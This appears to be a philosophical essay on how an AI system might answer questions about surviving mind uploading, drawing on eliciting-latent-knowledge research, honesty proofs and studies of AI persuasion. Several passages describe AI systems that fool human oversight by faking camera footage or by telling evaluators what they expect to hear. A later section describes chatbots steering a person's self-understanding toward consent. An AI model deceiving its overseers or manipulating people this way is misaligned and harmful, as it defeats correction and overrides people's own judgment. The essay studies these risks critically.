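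AI safety researchers already worry about how to get a system to report what it knows, a problem called eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain it with an imaginary vault. An AI system guards a diamond by choosing plans whose predicted camera footage looks good to people. One of those plans might swap the diamond for a fake without anyone noticing. The system may have had to work out what would happen to the diamond in order to predict the footage, so its owners would like to train it to answer "Is the diamond still there?" But they can grade its answers only in cases they understand, and in those cases two ways of answering would score equally well. A "direct translator" puts the system's own picture of events into human words, while a "human simulator" gives whatever answer a person would reach from the footage. Their answers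 differ only when the footage fools people, which is when the owners most need the truth.

Ana's question is harder than the one about the diamond. Anyone who could see inside the vault would know whether the diamond was there, but Dave's sisters knew everything that had happened to him and still disagreed about whether he was alive. A perfect direct translator could tell Ana what will happen to her brain and what the upload will remember, but that might not answer her question, because people have never settled how the word "survive" applies to uploads.

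### Lookalikes, tiny machines and a chair

Christiano and colleagues limit themselves to "narrow" elicitation, which covers questions that people already understand and that would have a clear answer for anyone who knew what was going on. Some of their examples concern identity. Suppose a camera shows someone who looks just as she did yesterday. Normally the explanation is that people don't change much in a day. But someone might have kidnapped her and put a lookalike in her place, or tiny computers might now control some of her neurons. In both cases she looks normal only because someone worked to make her look that way. The system should be able to distinguish these histories from the ordinary one, even if it can't explain the technology.

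How much the system has to report depends on what people assume about the cause. If Bob says "7" when someone asks him for a random number, nobody expects an explanation beyond chance, so the system may call the answer random even if a tiny machine in his brain determined which number he said. If Bob says that Paris is the capital of France, people assume that he learned this and remembers it. If someone has replaced that part of his brain with a machine that works out the answer, it would be false to say that he gave it because he learned it in school.

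Christiano and colleagues treat a chair in the same way. If somebody replaces it one tiny piece at a time between 7:05 and 7:06, it may be unclear whether it is still the same chair. But it would plainly be wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. They don't much care whether the system calls it the same chair, as long as the system can explain why it looks the same.

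This rule would help Ana's family. Suppose the upload tells her brother, Marcos, a joke from their childhood. It may know the joke because the scan copied the part of Ana's brain that stored it, or because the clinic trained a chatbot on her letters. On any view that allows people to survive uploading, this difference could decide whether Ana survived, so the system should report which happened.

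The rule doesn't answer Ana's question, and Christiano and colleagues didn't intend it to. They set borderline cases aside, partly because they think research should start with unmistakable failures. They also argue that "as soon as it's ambiguous whether humans are alive", something has already gone wrong, so a safe system need not get such cases right. That is sensible if an AI system has altered people without asking them, but Ana is choosing the procedure herself. If she goes ahead, it will be unclear whether she is alive, even if the clinic and the system do everything properly.

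In the online discussion on the page of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which published the work, Charlie Steiner doubted that sameness can be treated as a fact about the object alone. If it matters how people define "the same diamond", Steiner argued, assuming that the sameness is in the diamond will cause trouble, especially if something is searching for cases where the details of the definition make a difference. In another reply, one of the researchers behind the work accepted that they would need firmer concepts if every counterexample were a borderline case, but said that it was still easy to find cases where algorithms clearly failed. That reply is fair for diamonds, but a system that got every clear case right would still have no answer for Ana.

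### Honest answers to an unclear question

Later formal work leaves the same gap. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) represents the world as a set of variables linked by cause and effect. Each question is about the value of one variable, such as whether the sun was shining. An answer is truthful if it gives the actual value, and honest if it gives the most probable value according to the system's own model.

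They prove that feedback on a system's behaviour can't guarantee honesty, even if the feedback is perfect throughout training. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every one right, but would miss some subtler faults. A system that says whether the code is correct then earns the same reward on every training example as one that says what the engineer would say. A training method with no other way to choose between them may produce the second system, which would repeat the engineer's mistakes on harder code. If the engineer makes predictable mistakes during training, every system that does as well as possible by the engineer's feedback will learn to repeat them.

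The proof assumes that people and the system share the same variables, and that each question clearly refers to one of them. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about a variable that matches nothing in the system's model. Ana's question may be about such a variable. The system's model could include whether her neurons still exist, how many of her memories the upload has and whether the upload is conscious. If it has no separate variable for whether she survives, the definition of honesty doesn't apply until someone decides which of the others "survive" refers to.

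The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong calls the general task concept extrapolation. AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) explains it as extending a concept sensibly to situations where things are different, as with "mass" after physicists discovered special relativity. Physicists could then use either rest mass or relativistic mass, which are practically equal at everyday speeds, as long as they said which they meant. Ana can likewise distinguish the survival of her mind from the survival of her body. But she also wants to know which to care about, and she can't learn that by defining her terms more clearly.

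A better judge might not help either. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes training a language model under many standards of oversight, from poor to good, so that it can later answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. In the vault example, an ideal evaluator would know where the diamond was. But if Braddon-Mitchell and Miller are right, two evaluators could know everything about Ana's scan, make no mistakes and still disagree about whether she survived it.

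If Ana's own attitudes help settle whether she survives, the human simulator looks less like a failure, because predicting what a fully informed Ana would say after careful reflection would come close to giving the right answer. But a system that predicted only what she would believe after a pleasant conversation with the upload might count a good chatbot as her survival. An AI system therefore has to act as a direct translator about what happens in the clinic, and can consult her attitudes only about whether to call it survival.

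### Three ways to defer

Suppose Ana tells the system that she thinks she would survive. Under evidential deference, the system treats her belief as evidence of a fact that doesn't depend on her, as a doctor treats a patient's report of where it hurts. Under constitutive deference, it treats her attitudes as part of what makes the answer true, just as a couple's consent is part of what makes them married. Under decisional deference, it acts on her choice whatever the truth about identity is. A surgeon who accepts a Jehovah's Witness's refusal of a blood transfusion defers to her decision in this way, without sharing her religion.

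The theories of survival give different assessments of each.

| Theory | Evidential deference | Constitutive deference | Decisional deference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realist | Ana knows what she remembers and values, but has no special knowledge of what survival is | Wrong, and it could lead her to her death | Leaves the choice to her, but she may choose death thinking it is survival |
| Private | Her words are good evidence of her attitudes, but the attitudes do more than provide evidence | Right, if she would keep those attitudes after reflection | Lets her act on the attitudes that settle the answer |
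| Public | A local lawyer may know more than she does about how people treat uploads | Wrong, because the whole community's practices count | Leaves the choice to her, but she needs to know those practices first |
| Assessor-relative | Her words are good evidence only of what is true relative to her | Right for her question, wrong for her brother's | Suits choices that are hers alone, but gives no rule for shared ones |
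| Narrative | Her story is useful evidence if it fits the facts | Partly right on Schechtman's 1996 view, but wrong on Schroeder's, where the best story counts whoever tells it | Lets her choose how her story continues |

Decisional deference is the best option, since on each theory the choice could be Ana's even if she is wrong about what will happen to her. Constitutive deference is the riskiest, because it is right only if a disputed theory is true. A system that doesn't know which theory is true can let Ana decide, but it shouldn't tell her that her attitudes guarantee her survival.

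### What to tell Ana, her brother and the court

Suppose Ana looks forward to waking up as an upload and dreads any pain the upload might feel, which she regards as her own. Marcos thinks only the body counts for survival. Her will leaves him her house, and a probate court may have to decide whether the will has taken effect.

Before the scan, the system could tell Ana: "The scan will destroy your brain. A computer will then run a model of it, which I expect to be conscious, to have nearly all your memories and to believe that it is you. People who agree about all this still disagree about whether you would survive. If a person continues wherever her mind does, you would. But if a person is her body, you would die in the scanner, and someone else would wake up with your memories. Some philosophers think whether you survive depends partly on what you care about. From what you have told me,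 you would survive by that standard, but I can't promise that it is correct."

After the scan, Marcos asks whether his sister is dead. The system could tell him: "The scan destroyed Ana's brain, and her body is dead. If a person is her body, as you believe, she is dead too. Ana cared more about her mind continuing, and the upload has her memories and thinks of you as its brother. I can't show that you are wrong to grieve or that the upload is wrong to call itself Ana. I think it is conscious, so how you treat it can probably hurt it."

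The AI system could tell the court, "Ana's body died on Tuesday. One upload is running, and it has nearly all her memories and understands these proceedings. Her will takes effect if the law treats the death of the body as the death of the person, but not if it treats an upload as the person the clinic scanned. The scan can't show which rule the court should apply. I can explain how each would affect Marcos, Ana's creditors and other people who are considering uploading."

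The three answers don't contradict one another, because they describe the same events and each states the standard that supports its verdict. A good test is whether Ana, Marcos and the judge could read one another's answers without finding that the system had misled anyone.

Unconditional answers would fail this test. Suppose the system told Ana "You will survive" and Marcos "Your sister is dead". Both statements could be true on the assessor-relative view, but one would be false on the private view or a realist one. If Miller's non-cognitivism is right, the system would in effect be encouraging Ana to identify with the upload and Marcos to mourn her.

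Ana may feel that the conditional answer avoids her question. The system can add that philosophers in the 2020 survey leaned towards the view that the person dies in such cases. If there is a fact about survival, that is some evidence about it, though the experts are far from agreement. Otherwise, she learns only what philosophers tend to think or care about. The system can also ask questions that help her understand her own view, such as whether she would still go ahead if she were sure that the person who woke up would be somebody else.

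### Whose mistake would it be?

The best argument for deferring to Ana's choice is that it is her life. If she can understand the procedure and weigh the risk, she has the same claim to decide as a patient considering a dangerous operation. Nobody else is clearly better placed to judge. The system has more information about neurons than she does, but that doesn't settle whether she would survive, and neither philosophers nor her brother can show that their answer is right. This supports letting her decide, but it doesn't make her belief about survival true.

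Ana might also have good reason to choose the upload even if she expected to die. Walker argues that uploading preserves a person as a type but not as a token. Two copies of a novel are different tokens of the same type, and one can outlast the other. Walker thinks someone may reasonably decide that preserving the type is worth losing the token. Ana may want her jokes and her way of teaching to continue, or want Marcos to have someone who remembers their parents. A system that refused to help unless it could establish that she would survive would be replacing her view of what matters with its own.

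Realists can reply that a mistake about survival could be fatal. If people are their bodies, an AI system that told everyone their own attitudes settled the question would lead people to choose uploading and die. The uploads would still thank the system, but this would be little evidence that anyone had survived. A human adviser who made this mistake could mislead a few dozen people, but an AI system could mislead millions.

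The risk matters more when a person has more to lose. Suppose there is a one in ten chance that uploading preserves a person, and that Ana's upload would run for ten years. She would give up three weeks of life for an expected gain of one year. A healthy woman of thirty might give up fifty years, and even if her upload ran for a hundred years, her expected gain would be only ten. This calculation assumes that there is a fact about whether a person survives uploading, and nobody knows the real probability. But it shows why the system could reasonably help Ana now and advise the younger woman to wait.

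Too much caution is also risky for Ana. If uploading preserves people and the system talks her out of it, she will lose years of life. She has three weeks to live, so she can't wait for better arguments or a safer procedure as the younger woman can.

Even if Ana has the final say about entering the scanner, her authority doesn't extend to everything that follows. If sincerely identifying with an upload were enough to stop an inheritance, anyone who could pay for a scan could keep a fortune indefinitely, whatever her heirs thought. If Ana had committed fraud, and her attitudes settled who she was, she could escape her guilt by coming to regard the upload as a stranger. Her employer or bank might have signed contracts with her without ever agreeing to deal with an upload. The others affected have a claim to rules that Ana can't change by herself.

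### What Ana wants to keep

A system that defers to Ana's choice still has to find out what she wants, and her wishes may conflict. Armstrong has proposed a way to combine a person's preferences into one utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome. The process, which he describes in the Future of Life Institute's *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019), starts from "partial" preferences, which people form while thinking about a small part of the world. For example, someone might prefer to see a film with a friend without having thought about anything beyond that evening.

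By default, Armstrong adds up a person's preferences about the world, so a large gain on one can make up for a loss on another. He thinks preferences about one's own identity are more fragile, and combines them in a way that avoids losing too much on any of them.

The difference could change the advice Ana gets. Suppose she wants to keep her memories and to stay in her own body, and the system scores each option out of ten on both. The upload gets nine for memory and zero for body. A drug that would give her another year but damage her memory gets four for each. If the system adds the scores, the upload wins by nine to eight. If it compares only each option's lower score, the drug wins by four to zero. Armstrong's method leans toward the second rule but is less extreme.

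This is only a default, and Ana's preferences about her own preferences can override it. The system should give her attachment to her body less weight if she regards it as a habit she would like to lose, but not if she feels it is part of who she is. This is a good feature of the proposal, because a choice between body and memory depends heavily on which parts of herself she is willing to change.

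However, Ana may not have a settled preference for the system to find. Armstrong says that what people come to want in situations they have never considered depends partly on the order in which they hear about the options. He is therefore wary of futures in which our moral categories start to break down. A future with uploading could easily be one of them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) also argues that utility functions don't allow for the possibility that some values can't be measured against each other. Ana may be unable to say how many memories would make up for never holding her brother's hand again, and the scores would then make her preferences look more precise than they are.

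Even a perfect version of Armstrong's method would show only what to do for Ana, given what she wants. A private conventionalist might also use some of its results to work out whether she would survive, but a realist would say that this confuses her preferences about what to preserve with the facts about what her survival requires.

### One upload, one vote

Ana's preferences also can't settle what she may demand of other people after the scan. The essay *3. Uploading*, part of a series on AI and ethics, proposes a rule called "One Upload, One Vote". If Ana uploads destructively, the upload inherits her vote and her human rights, and counts as one person when society adds up everyone's welfare. If the upload makes copies of itself, they must all share that single allotment. If the scan had left Ana alive, she and her upload would have to share it.

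The rule counts biological individuals, whatever later happens to them, so nobody can gain votes by copying herself. Officials could also apply it without deciding whether anyone survived. Marcos, for example, could accept the upload as the holder of Ana's vote while still believing that his sister was dead.

The essay argues that uploads would have human desires and would resent being treated as slaves or second-class citizens. People who knew they would be treated this way would presumably refuse to upload, or would campaign for upload rights while still alive. The essay allows an exception for people with no other way to escape death. That exception covers Ana, who might accept very bad terms for any chance of living, so her agreement would not show that the terms were fair.

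A commenter on the essay objects that no society gives every human being a vote, and that membership rules have always excluded many people. The author replies that technologically advanced societies can't safely keep a large oppressed class, because angry people with technical skills can do enormous damage. But the commenter suspects this danger wouldn't protect uploads, since others could switch off the troublemakers or copy them less often. This seems right, and it means uploads would especially need legal protection when they had little power to demand it.

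The proposal also treats protections that each copy needs in full as if copies could share them. Two copies of Ana could each have half a vote, or take turns casting a whole one. But they couldn't divide a right not to be tortured, because if both are conscious, each can suffer fully. Counting their welfare as one person's would also mean that hurting either of them counted as only half as bad. It would be better for copies to share only votes, property and public benefits, and for each conscious copy to be protected separately.

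Even for votes, the rule would affect people who never upload. People normally lose their vote when they die, but an upload might keep one for centuries. Each generation of uploads would then add its votes to those of earlier ones, until people with bodies were a minority of voters. The essay raises a related concern about competition, because uploads might think faster than other people, make backups and merge their copies. It suggests banning some of these abilities or attaching conditions to them, such as less mental privacy or close supervision by an AI system that society can trust.

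Property needs its own rule, because a house can't belong entirely to both Marcos and the upload. A legislature might let uploads keep enough to pay for their computing and pass the rest to the heirs, or let people choose in advance between uploading and leaving an estate. The system should explain the rule that applies to Ana before she signs the consent form, because her decision may depend on whether whoever wakes up will own her house or need Marcos's permission to live there.

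## Is it circular to let people settle their own survival?

Suppose the system tells Ana that whether she survives the scan may depend partly on whether she expects to. She could fairly reply that she asked to find out what to expect. Four separate objections explain why this seems circular. First, if her belief is true because she holds it, there may be nothing for it to be about. Second, it seems that someone must already exist to hold the attitudes that are supposed to make her who she is. Third, the upload's claim that it survived may be worthless as evidence. Fourth, a system that plans to ask Ana after the scan must first decide who Ana is.

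### What the belief is about

In *The Analogy of Religion, Natural and Revealed* (1736), the English clergyman Joseph Butler accused Locke of this kind of circularity. Locke had explained personal identity by a person's consciousness of her past. Butler objected that consciousness of personal identity "presupposes, and therefore cannot constitute" that identity, just as knowing something cannot make it true. A woman who remembers swimming as a child remembers that she herself was swimming, so it must already have been her in the water. Michael Ayers notes that Leibniz had made much the same point earlier.

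Sydney Shoemaker later answered Butler by describing memory without saying whose past it is about. A person has a quasi-memory of an experience if she seems to remember it, someone had it, and their having it caused her apparent memory in the right way. Locke's followers can then use quasi-memory to define personal identity without presupposing identity. David Wiggins, in *Locke, Butler and the Stream of Consciousness* (1976), also advises readers to be very critical of any attempt to show that the circle in Locke's theory is irreducible.

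The simplest attitude-based theory cannot avoid circularity in this way. It holds that for Ana to survive is just for her to believe that she will survive. On this theory, then, what she believes is that she believes that she will survive. Spelling out "survive" again only adds another "she believes that". We never reach anything about the scanner, her brain or the upload, so the belief has no content.

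Conativists avoid the circularity because the attitudes they count are directed at relations that can be described without mentioning identity. A technician could say exactly how the upload's memories came from Ana's neurons without saying whether the upload is Ana. If Ana's anticipation follows that relation, then on their view survival consists in that relation for her. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller therefore call themselves reductionists, meaning they think facts about survival consist in other facts, which we can state without presupposing identity.

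But the attitudes must also not presuppose identity. An actor rehearsing a torture scene may vividly imagine the pain without anticipating it. If the only difference is that someone who anticipates pain thinks it will be *hers*, the definition again relies on identity. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller avoid the circle by treating anticipation as basic, but this doesn't tell us how to recognise anticipation. A conativist could add that anticipation typically makes people tense up, lie awake and ask for a painkiller in advance, and the actor does none of this. Identifying an attitude by its effects works fairly well for anticipation and dread, but less well for guilt, because it is hard to feel guilty about a theft without thinking that one committed it. Zimmerman's variant, which relies on the upload's guilt and pride about Ruth's life, is therefore more exposed to Butler's objection than a theory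 that relies on anticipation.

Butler would have had another objection. He says that when a man swears the same tree has stood somewhere for fifty years, he means only that it is the same for purposes such as property, since every particle of it may have changed. Butler thought people remain the same in a stricter sense. If they didn't, he argued, nobody would have more reason to care about tomorrow's self than about any other person. Conativists think people's special concern for certain later stages comes first and needs no stricter sameness to justify it. Butler might still reply that they have described only the looser sameness that trees have, and not survival, but that is a disagreement about what survival is and doesn't show that their definition is circular.

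Theories built on beliefs have more trouble using the conativist reply. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller object that such beliefs lack content until other attitudes supply it. Narrative theories face a similar difficulty, because a life story is already about what happened to "me".

Kovacs can answer them, but only because he assumes that many overlapping objects exist whatever anyone believes. We can treat Ana's beliefs about herself as a list of conditions with a blank where "I" would go: "___ was once a child", "___ taught for thirty years", "___ will wake up after the scan". We then look for the object that best satisfies the list. One object in Ana's chair ends in the scanner and fails the last condition, while another continues as the upload and meets it. Whether an object meets a condition doesn't depend on Ana's beliefs, so finding out what "I" refers to is like solving an equation for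 an unknown. Someone who thinks there is only one thinker in the chair can't use this answer, because they don't have several candidates to choose from.

Kovacs also allows people to be wrong about themselves. He imagines a man who commits a horrible crime, can't bear the guilt, and comes to believe sincerely that he never did it. If he still hides from the police and wants to make amends to the victims, most of his beliefs fit someone who committed the crime, so he did commit it. If he goes to the police as a witness to what he regards as another man's crime, he may be right that he is innocent. The second verdict is hard to accept, but the first shows that, on this theory, holding a belief about yourself doesn't by itself make it true.

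The theory is less helpful to someone who hasn't made up her mind. Kovacs describes a traveller's attitude to the teletransporter as "a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy", because she survives if she expects to and dies if she expects to die. If Ana has no settled view and asks which one to adopt, nothing about the scan favours either. Conativism has the same limitation for people like the philosophy student, who wants to know what to care about before she cares. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller call her concept of survival "empty", because it implies that she should fear the pains of any future that is hers but doesn't specify which futures are hers. None of this makes the theories circular, but Ana can't use them to find out what to expect.

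### Who holds the attitudes

Merricks objects in an aside that people must exist before they can establish conventions, so if their existence consists partly in those conventions, it seems they must exist before they exist. Nations don't have this problem, because the people who create a nation can exist without it. For persons, Merricks sees one possible reply, that thoughts can exist prior to any thinker, but he doubts that this is possible.

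A less exotic way to avoid the circularity is to appeal to person-stages. The stage of Ana that exists this afternoon has a brain and can dread the scan, whichever later stages turn out to be hers. On a conativist view, this stage's attitudes settle how far the longer-lasting person extends, much as people who exist before a nation can found it.

A stage may seem too brief to have the relevant attitudes. Nobody can dread anything in an instant, and a life story takes years to develop. If we had to know which stages belong to the same person before we could say that they shared a thought, the account would be circular again. But we can group the stages of a thought by their causal links, since the first half of a sentence leads to the second half in the same brain. That is enough for a moment of dread, but it is less convincing for a life story that someone revises over forty years, unless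 the theory counts only the version she has in mind now.

In *Conventionalism about Persons and Reflexive Reference*, Longenecker presses the objection with Swampman, an example he adapts from the philosopher Donald Davidson. Lightning strikes a tree in a swamp and, by pure coincidence, produces a being molecularly identical to a human. No person or animal with attitudes has ever existed before. Swampman could apparently think, although there were no earlier attitudes to bring a thinker into existence. Braddon-Mitchell and Miller had answered Merricks by pointing to simpler forerunners of our conventions, such as a squirrel's habit of storing nuts, but there were none of these before Swampman either.

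The example refutes the view that no thinker exists until attitudes create one. It is a much weaker objection to *How to be a Conventional Person*, which describes a person as a conscious being combined with certain conventions. Swampman can be a conscious being first and become a person when he starts to care about his future. The same answer removes the circularity that Merricks objects to, but it means that attitudes don't explain why there is anyone to think at all.

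It also leaves open what the thinker means by "I", a question Longenecker's own proposal addresses. Priya lives among people who treat teletransportation as ordinary travel. An hour before her journey, she asks an attendant, "Will I survive?" She is worried that the machine will malfunction and produce nothing, or a badly disfigured version of her, and the attendant reassures her by citing its excellent safety record. Half an hour later, she asks again. The attendant repeats the safety record, but this time Priya wants to know whether the woman who arrives would be her even if the machine works properly.

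Longenecker calls the first context "empirical", because Priya doesn't know what will happen. He thinks attitudes determine what "I" refers to in such contexts. He calls the second "reflexive". There Priya takes the facts about the machine for granted, and "I" refers to whoever is thinking her thought. What that thinker can survive doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. The distinction applies to the past too. If someone asks Priya whether she travelled abroad as a child, she can say yes, because the other person wants to know about her experience of travel. But if someone grants that she has a certain child's memories and asks whether that child was really *her*, the answer may be no.

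The answer to Priya's second question depends on which things think. If only momentary stages think, the thinker won't survive the journey, but it wouldn't survive staying at home either, so Priya has no reason to avoid the machine. If the longer objects that contain those stages also think, many thinkers are asking the question, each about itself. One ends when her body does, and another continues wherever her mind does. They all have the same evidence, so Priya can't know which of them she is. Longenecker adds a third, the "tele-depender", which will continue after the journey only if she travels. Because travelling would end the first thinker and staying at home would end the third, he concludes that the considerations cancel out and that it is reasonable for her to go.

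This argument seems to permit too much. The theory of objects behind it allows so many objects that one of them consists of Priya's stages until noon and then, only if she jumps off a cliff at noon, of her neighbour's stages. By the same standard, that object is thinking Priya's thoughts now, and it continues past noon only if she jumps. If it counts equally, jumping is reasonable too. Longenecker could exclude it by requiring a closer connection between earlier and later stages, such as memory, but that would assume an answer to Priya's question about which connections are close enough.

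Even so, Longenecker's proposal avoids the circle, because the thinker's existence doesn't depend on attitudes. Ana already accepts that the scan will work as planned, so she is asking Priya's second question. If he is right, her attitudes can't settle the answer, and constitutive deference would be a mistake on that question. Her attitudes can still help determine whether most of what she says about her past is true.

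### What an upload's word is worth

After a successful scan, the upload says, "I survived." The system should use Bayes' rule to update its confidence that Ana survived. It multiplies the probability it gave to survival beforehand by the probability that the upload would say this if Ana had survived, then divides by the overall probability that the upload would say it.

Let the system begin with a probability of 0.4 that Ana survived. The upload has her memories, so if she survived, the probability that it will say so is 0.98. But if she died, the upload has the same memories and the same inclination to speak, so the probability is still 0.98. The new probability is

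(0.98 × 0.4) / (0.98 × 0.4 + 0.98 × 0.6) = 0.392 / 0.98 = 0.4.

The report leaves the probability at 0.4. Ten thousand happy uploads saying the same thing would too, if each was equally likely to say it whether or not it was the original person. The system could treat the report as confirmation only by assuming that the speaker was Ana, which is what it was trying to determine.

The report can still be evidence that the equipment worked. Suppose one scan in ten fails and produces nothing that can speak, and the system hasn't yet checked Ana's. Its initial probability that she survived is then 0.9 × 0.4, or 0.36. Hearing the upload speak rules out a failed scan and raises the probability to 0.4, but further reports can't raise it higher.

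Butler trusted this sort of testimony in ordinary life. He thought that someone who remembers doing something is as certain that she did it as that it was done at all. To the objection that her memory might deceive her, he replied that the same doubt applies to any proof, since following a proof also relies on memory. That is a good reply to a general doubt about memory, but the upload has a specific reason for doubt, because it knows that the clinic designed it to have Ana's memories whether or not it is Ana.

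The same words can carry weight for a conativist, because they are evidence of the upload's attitudes. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.4 that the upload regards Ana's past as its own in the way the theory requires. If it does, the probability that it will say "I survived" is again 0.98. If it doesn't, the probability is only 0.2, since it might say so just to comfort Marcos. The calculation is now

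(0.98 × 0.4) / (0.98 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) = 0.392 / 0.512 ≈ 0.77.

Whether this is also the probability that Ana survived depends on whose attitudes count, and when. On Zimmerman's variant, the upload's concern for Ana's past can make it a continuation of her, so its report is evidence that she survived. On the rule of equal perspectives, the report is evidence only that she survived relative to the upload's attitudes.

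On the rule of the moment, only Ana's attitudes during the scan count, so the upload's later claim, "I survived", doesn't help settle whether she did. But if the upload says, "I remember looking forward to waking up," that is evidence of what Ana felt in the scanner, provided her last memories were copied accurately. Ruth's upload would also say "I survived", but it would remember saying goodbye for ever, and on this rule that memory is evidence that Ruth died.

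### Choosing whom to ask

Before the scan, Ana gives the system one more instruction: "If anything is unclear afterwards, ask me." If the system asks the upload, it has already treated the upload as Ana, and if it asks Marcos because he is her heir, it has treated her as dead. Asking the upload whether it is Ana doesn't help, because the system would first have to decide that the upload's answer is the one that counts. If there were two uploads, each might say that it is Ana.

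Christiano and colleagues describe a procedure that avoids this problem, although they designed it for a different one. They wanted to know how an AI system that answered simple questions honestly could pursue a good long-term future for someone who can't yet judge what would be good. Such a person can still compare what might happen to her over the next day. The system describes possible people she could hand her decisions to, and she picks the one she trusts most as her delegate. For example, she might prefer the version of herself who has had dinner to the one who missed it. The system then predicts whom that delegate would pick, and repeats this for many steps. Finally, it chooses the action that it predicts the last delegate would like best.

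Christiano and colleagues say that most people would usually pick a slightly later version of themselves because people trust versions similar to themselves. They also allow someone to choose another person if she is about to die or thinks that person is wiser. Ana could therefore name the upload, Marcos or an old colleague. She could even name the upload while believing that it would be someone else, as people name executors for their wills. The system only has to identify who is giving the instruction now, so it can follow Ana's choice without deciding who she will be after the scan.

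This removes the circle by replacing the question of identity with one of trust, which is an improvement for many practical decisions. Ana may care more about whether the person who decides what to do with her letters will be kind and sensible than about whether that person is her.

But when Ana names a delegate, she doesn't learn whether she will be there after the scan. The delegate also may not have all the rights she had. If the upload is Ana, it can change its mind about her plans because they are its own, but if it is only her delegate, it has just the powers she gave it, and Marcos could object if it went beyond them. Ana's trust in Marcos also doesn't give him the right to switch off a conscious upload that may be someone else.

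Small mistakes at each step might also lead to a final delegate whose values Ana would hate, even though each delegate trusted the next. Christiano and colleagues reply that ordinary life is the same kind of "bucket brigade", since people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow. The comparison is fair when people change slowly among friends who knew them before, but it is less reassuring if the first delegate is an upload that could edit itself before choosing the next.

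Ana's chain also differs from the one Braddon-Mitchell and Miller allow, in which Audrey is content to let her later attitudes decide what she survives. When Ana names a delegate, she may be giving that delegate only the authority to make decisions. The last delegate could have all the authority she meant to pass on without being Ana by anyone's standard, including her own.

### Which circles are vicious

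A theory is viciously circular if we need its answer before we can begin to work that answer out. The theory that people survive simply by believing that they will is viciously circular, and so is any theory on which there is no thinker until attitudes create one. Conativism avoids the problem as long as we can distinguish anticipation from imagination without mentioning identity, and Kovacs's theory avoids it if the overlapping objects it needs exist.

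An AI system could reason in a vicious circle without holding any of these theories. Suppose a clinic's system scans Ana, asks the upload whether she survived, and records its "yes" as a success. The system treats the upload as Ana when it asks the question, then uses the answer to show that the upload is Ana. A conativist who counts the upload's attitudes could accept the record as evidence that Ana survived, but to anyone else it would show only that the scan had produced an upload that talks like her.

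## Can someone exploit deference by changing how people see themselves?

A clinic that records an upload's "yes" as a success has an incentive to get its uploads to say yes. If people's attitudes help settle whether they survive, the clinic may be able to record a death as a survival without improving the scan. Maggie's case was a mild example, since the teletransporter's makers themselves offered the therapy to change how she felt about it.

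### Three ways to change the answer

Suppose Ana cares only about her body, and so expects the scan to kill her. To change her mind beforehand, the clinic has its chatbot ask about her years as a teacher and dwell on everything she passed on to her pupils. Within a week she is looking forward to waking up in the computer. On private conativism, she would now survive the scan if the attitudes that count are the ones she has when it happens.

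The chatbot doesn't have to mention uploading at first. *Knowing oneself with and through AI* (2025) points out that a chatbot can shape the story a person tells about herself by asking questions and offering interpretations. *Rewriting the Self* (2026), a study of people who used AI to reframe their personal stories, found that some users saw the AI as a mirror or as another self, and that how they saw it affected whether the new story felt authentic and their own. So if the chatbot led Ana to a story in which her body hardly matters, she might feel she had worked it out herself.

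The clinic could also leave Ana alone and adjust the upload. Technicians who can run a brain on a computer can presumably also edit it, so that the upload feels proud of Ana's past and never doubts that it is her. On Zimmerman's variant, which counts the upload's own feelings about the past, this might be enough for Ana to survive. A careful scan might keep 95 per cent of a person's memories but leave one upload in five wondering whether it is an impostor. A cheap scan might keep only 60 per cent, but the clinic could then edit the upload to remove any doubt. A clinic that went by its uploads' attitudes would have good reason to sell the cheap scan.

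Finally, the clinic could try to change how the community treats uploads. It could pay employers to keep uploads on their staff, lobby for laws that let uploads keep their houses, and sponsor dramas in which families welcome uploads home. If public conventionalism is true, people might then survive a scan that would have killed them before. Much of this is ordinary campaigning, and uploads will need campaigners to win any rights, so it is harder to say what would be wrong with it.

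A private conativist may reply that if the theory is true and Ana's new attitudes meet its conditions, she really does survive, and the clinic has saved her life. But judged by the attitudes she had a week earlier, the clinic has talked her into her own death. Under Miller's prudential relativism, Ana would have had a reason to refuse the conversation, as Maggie had a reason to refuse therapy, but Ana could act on that reason only if she knew what the conversation was for.

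Realists face a version of this problem too. They don't think a chatbot can change whether Ana survives the scan, but if the scan kills people, the chatbot can still persuade her to consent to it. An edited upload can hide her death from her brother, and a successful campaign can stop the neighbours from calling it a death. A system that defers only to Ana's decision, and takes no view about identity, would still carry out a decision the clinic had shaped.

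### How persuasive are AI systems?

The best recent experiments on AI persuasion concern politics, charity and shopping rather than survival. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people to rate a policy from 0 to 100, discuss it by text with a persuader and then rate it again. Compared with a chat about something unrelated, AI systems in the first two experiments moved the ratings by an average of 13.9 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3 points, although they had chosen the topics and spent about eight hours preparing. In another experiment, AI raised more money for a charity than professional fundraisers did, so it can change what people do as well as what they say.

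The AI systems seem to have won by making more claims, about 37 checkable ones per conversation. When limited to human speed and message length, they made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Listeners' sense that a persuader had made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate. Ana would have little chance of checking 37 claims about neuroscience and personal identity in 15 minutes.

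Other studies have also found that AI can be persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that language models shifted views on immigration by 0.203 scale points, compared with 0.135 for human persuaders. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), between 22.4 and 61.1 per cent of people chose a sponsored book, depending on the experimental condition. If people had chosen at random among the five books, 20 per cent would have chosen a sponsored one.

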